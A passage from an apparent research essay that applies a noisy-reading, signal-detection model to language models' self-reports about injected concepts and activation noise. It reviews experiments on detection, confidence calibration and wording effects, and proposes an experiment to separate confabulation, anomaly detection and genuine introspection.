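| 0 | 50% | 90% |
| 1 | 84% | 74% |
| 1.645 | 95% | 50% |
| 2.5 | 99% | 80% |
| 3.29 | 99.95% | 95% |

The model's error rate is above 5 per cent up to a distance of 1.645 from the boundary when it judges the strength, and up to 3.29, twice as far, when it judges its own reliability. Similarly, in the unmarked clock example, each further level of knowledge required another margin.

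In many experiments, the model only has to report whether there was a disturbance, so the boundary is at zero, the end of the scale. Suppose a model wrongly answers yes in 10 per cent of trials without a disturbance. If its responses vary continuously with the strength of the disturbance, it also answers yes about 10 per cent of the time when the disturbance is extremely weak. Yes is now the right answer, so its accuracy drops from 90 to about 10 per cent, then climbs as the disturbance gets stronger. The rate of yes answers is therefore easier to interpret than accuracy.

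### Other explanations of the same answers

If a model confabulates, making up a plausible answer without using its internal state, it should answer yes equally often at every injection strength. If injections merely make the model more inclined to say yes, it should answer yes more often as strength increases, but to unrelated questions too. If the model detects anomalies in general, it should respond the same way to an odd text as to an equally disruptive injection.

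An anomaly detector would also have an unreliable range, because being unusual is a matter of degree. A smooth curve is therefore compatible with both anomaly detection and a more specific self-report, and only the controls can distinguish them. Experiments at a single strength cannot show a curve. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, for example, mainly used the layer and strength at which Gemma did best.

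### Comparing two injections

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, injected ten concepts into Llama 3.1 8B at strengths from 1 to 5 and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. They scored its answers relative to its usual preference for answering no. For injections at the earliest layer, accuracy rose from 59.5 per cent at strength 1 to 97.3 per cent at strength 5, much as the noisy-reading model predicts.

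They then asked questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. At strength 5, the injections raised the score for yes, relative to no, by 3.22 points on these questions and 3.19 on the question about injected thoughts. Across all layers and strengths, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999, so the rising curve reflected only a growing tendency to say yes.

A second experiment avoided this problem by injecting the same concept into two sentences at different strengths and asking the model which injection was stronger. Each pair of strengths appeared in both orders, so a preference for one position could not raise its accuracy. With injections at layer 3, the model was right 83 per cent of the time for strengths 3 and 7, and 73 per cent for 2 and 6. It did worse on 3 and 5 than on 3 and 7, as expected if a smaller gap is harder to detect. From layer 15 onwards,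 accuracy averaged 47 per cent, about the same as guessing.

These results support the prediction that accuracy rises with distance, but four pairs of strengths are too few to show the shape of the curve. If the noise in the reading of each injection has the same standard deviation σ, the model should be right with probability Φ(gap/(σ√2)), so pairs with the same gap should give the same accuracy. But the 83 per cent accuracy for strengths 3 and 7 implies a σ of about 3.0, while the 73 per cent for 2 and 6 implies about 4.6. This suggests that either the noise changes along the scale or equal steps in strength do not produce equal steps in the reading.

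Accuracy can also fall far from the boundary. When the model had to identify which of ten sentences contained an injection, it was most accurate at moderate strengths, reaching 88 per cent at strength 5 in layer 2. Hahami and colleagues suggest that stronger injections disrupt the model's normal computation. Lederman and Mahowald found that replies became less coherent as strength increased. The predictions therefore apply only to strengths at which the model still works properly.

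### Disturbances without meaning

Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, determined that range before running their main tests. In eight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters, they disturbed the activations for one sentence. In some trials they used *dropout*, which sets a random share of the activations to zero and scales up the rest. In others they added random noise, which is what the model has to detect and is separate from the noise in its reading.

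The researchers chose a range of disturbance strengths for each model. The weakest was too weak to help the model tell which of two sentences had been disturbed. At the strongest, the model still answered at least 95 per cent of simple comprehension questions correctly. For Qwen3 32B, the range was dropout rates from 18 to 54 per cent. The researchers then asked each model, at eleven strengths within its range, whether a disturbance had occurred.

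No model said yes in more than 12.6 per cent of trials without a disturbance, or in more than 16.2 per cent with the weakest one. When the disturbance was strongest, most models said yes in at least 66 per cent of trials with dropout and at least 95.9 per cent with noise. Between these extremes, the rate in five models roughly followed an S-shaped curve, which fits a noisy reading and counts against confabulation. A tendency to say yes does not explain the rise either, since no model said yes in more than 17.1 per cent of trials when Fornasiere and colleagues asked questions whose right answer was no, such as whether an English sentence was in French.

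The language model Olmo 3.1 32B rarely said yes, even though it was very good at picking out the disturbed sentence in a pair. Training on pairs of better and worse answers had made it more reluctant to say yes whenever a question had no clear answer, without making it less sensitive. In the noisy-reading model, this training raised the criterion without changing σ.

The study did not compare the disturbances with equally odd text, and other experiments give mixed evidence. When Zou and colleagues replaced a marked token with the concept's own word and injected nothing, their models seldom identified the word's position. But Singh and colleagues often misled models with a prompt saying that the model was obsessed with a concept. Neither experiment gradually varied how odd the text was.

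### Confidence in answers

Hahami and Fornasiere's experiments did not vary the noise in a model's reading or test how reliable its reports were. Research on confidence comes closer to testing reliability. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) had GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium classify at least 10,000 sentences per task, for example as positive or negative, and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so the models' ratings did not reflect some of the evidence behind their judgements.

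Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found similar ratios, from 0.62 to 0.92, for six models answering knowledge and mathematics questions. Each model's three most common ratings made up 78 to 92 per cent of its ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. Ratings this coarse could hide a smooth decline in the underlying signal. Every model had a higher ratio on a scale from 0 to 20.

Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, objects to using meta-d′ for open-ended questions because the measure requires a choice between two alternatives. Without one, researchers have to calculate both d′ and meta-d′ from the same table of confidence and correctness, so the ratio no longer compares a judgement with a separate assessment of it. The objection also affects Dai and Wang's ratios, because they calculate d′ in this way. Cacioli instead measures how much knowing a model's confidence reduces uncertainty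 about whether its answer is correct. Confidence here means the probability the model assigned to its own words, not a number it stated. For four models answering trivia questions, the reduction was between 15 and 30 per cent.

All three studies concern confidence in answers about the outside world, so they do not test the prediction that reports about the reliability of *self-reports* fail over a wider range. Even a ratio of 1 would not refute that prediction, because the calculation above assumes that the model uses all the information in its reading.

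Raising the temperature at which a model chooses its words is also not enough to test the effect of internal noise, because temperature changes the answer itself as well as the confidence in it. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026), Cacioli reports 168,000 trials in which raising the temperature shifted the criterion but also increased sensitivity, whereas more noise in the reading should reduce it.

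### A threshold that moves

At a temperature of zero, a model always gives the answer with the highest score. Suppose that its score for "yes" minus its score for "no" rises steadily with the strength of an injection. For one exact prompt, the model then outputs "no" up to some strength and "yes" from there on. Because the answers switch abruptly instead of following a smooth curve, the model may seem to avoid the limit, like the program that compared its stored confidence with 0.8.

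But that program's threshold was part of the condition it reported, whereas the model's threshold is the strength at which its two scores are equal, and this can change with the wording. Suppose that four ways of asking whether the strength is at least 4 have thresholds of 3.4, 3.8, 4.1 and 4.5. At a strength of 3.9, two of them produce a false yes, and at 4.2 one produces a false no. If thresholds are normally distributed across wordings, the share of wordings that produce a yes follows the same curve as before, with the spread of the thresholds in place of σ. Fornasiere and colleagues always took the highest-scoring answer, so their smooth curves came from differences between sentences, prompts and random disturbances.

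Small changes of wording can have large effects:

- Zou and colleagues' Llama model, which seldom answered "none" correctly when randomly ordered digits labelled the positions, did so 97 per cent of the time with letters in alphabetical order.
- Qwen3 32B correctly identified added noise in at most 14.5 per cent of trials when the options were "dropout" and "noise", but reached 86.7 per cent when they were "masking" and "jitter".
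- When Servajean and Servajean warned GPT-5 that one of its two answers carried a high risk, its criterion moved away from that answer. Between a warning about one answer and a warning about the other, it moved by more than 1.2 standard deviations.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that the prompt that raised detection from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent increased false alarms by only 0.6 percentage points. A lower criterion could explain this without any gain in sensitivity. If there were almost no false alarms before, a fall in the criterion from 5.0 to 2.5 standard deviations above the average reading without an injection would be enough. They also found clear signs of detection in the model's internal layers when it answered that there was no injection, as one would expect if the criterion was too high.

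A case with a different wording counts as similar if the model could easily have received that wording. A correct yes just above the boundary is then unsafe if another wording would have produced an incorrect yes just below it. Using only one wording would not help unless its threshold were exactly at the boundary.

### Reports without beliefs

Safety is a requirement on beliefs, and a model's "yes" may not express a belief. In Williamson's sense, believing something means relying on it as a premise. One could test for this by telling the model to skip every sentence with an injection of at least 4, then checking whether it skips the sentences for which it answers yes. If its answers and choices often disagree, the answers are not beliefs in his sense, and belief-safety does not apply to them.

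The limit on accurate reports would remain, because it does not depend on belief or knowledge. If the probability that the model says yes varies continuously with strength, the model cannot be accurate both at the boundary and just below it. Appealing to a constitutive connection does not avoid this limit, because the experimenter sets the strength, and the strength does not partly consist in what the model says about it. For the same reason, an experiment on injected strengths could not refute the view that human feelings partly consist in beliefs about them.

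### An experiment to separate the explanations

One could extend Hahami and colleagues' comparison task. Each trial would contain two ordinary sentences. The researchers would inject a concept into one at strength 4 and into the other at a strength between 1 and 7, with especially small steps around 4, and ask which injection was stronger. They would swap the sentences, use many wordings, take the highest-scoring answer, and include only strengths at which the model still answered comprehension questions. They would not train the model on the task. Five further conditions would separate the explanations:

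- *Extra noise*: add random noise to the activations for both sentences, at three levels. Since models can detect added noise, it must be equal in both sentences so that it does not reveal the answer.
- *Odd text*: replace one of the injections with text that becomes stranger by degrees. Match each degree to an injection that reduces accuracy on comprehension questions by the same amount.
- *Another concept*: inject "dust" into one sentence and "ocean" into the other, and ask which contains more of a thought about dust. *Don't Ask* (2026) shows why this matters. Models' numerical ratings of their own states changed when researchers altered those states, but often corresponded more closely to the internal trace of a different state.
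- *Unrelated questions*: keep the injections but ask, for example, which sentence mentions an animal. This would reveal a general tendency to choose the sentence with the stronger injection.
- *An outside reader*: give the same text to a copy of the model without injections. Any success it has must come from the text.

| Explanation | Larger gap in strength | Extra noise | Odd text against an injection | New wording |
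|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | Accuracy stays near 50% | No effect | Chooses as the outside reader does | May change the guess |
| General anomaly detection | Accuracy rises | Unreliable range widens | Chooses whichever is more disruptive | Threshold moves |
| Noisy self-report | Accuracy rises smoothly | Unreliable range widens | Chooses the injection | Threshold moves |
| Exact access | Accuracy jumps to 100% | No effect | Chooses the injection | No effect |

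After each comparison, the researchers would also ask the model whether its answers at those two strengths are right at least 95 per cent of the time, and check its reply against its measured accuracy. If the noisy-reading model is correct, these replies should be unreliable over a range about twice as wide as the range over which the comparisons are unreliable. If the replies became reliable as soon as the comparisons did, the model would have to get information about its own accuracy from something other than the reading it used to compare the injections.
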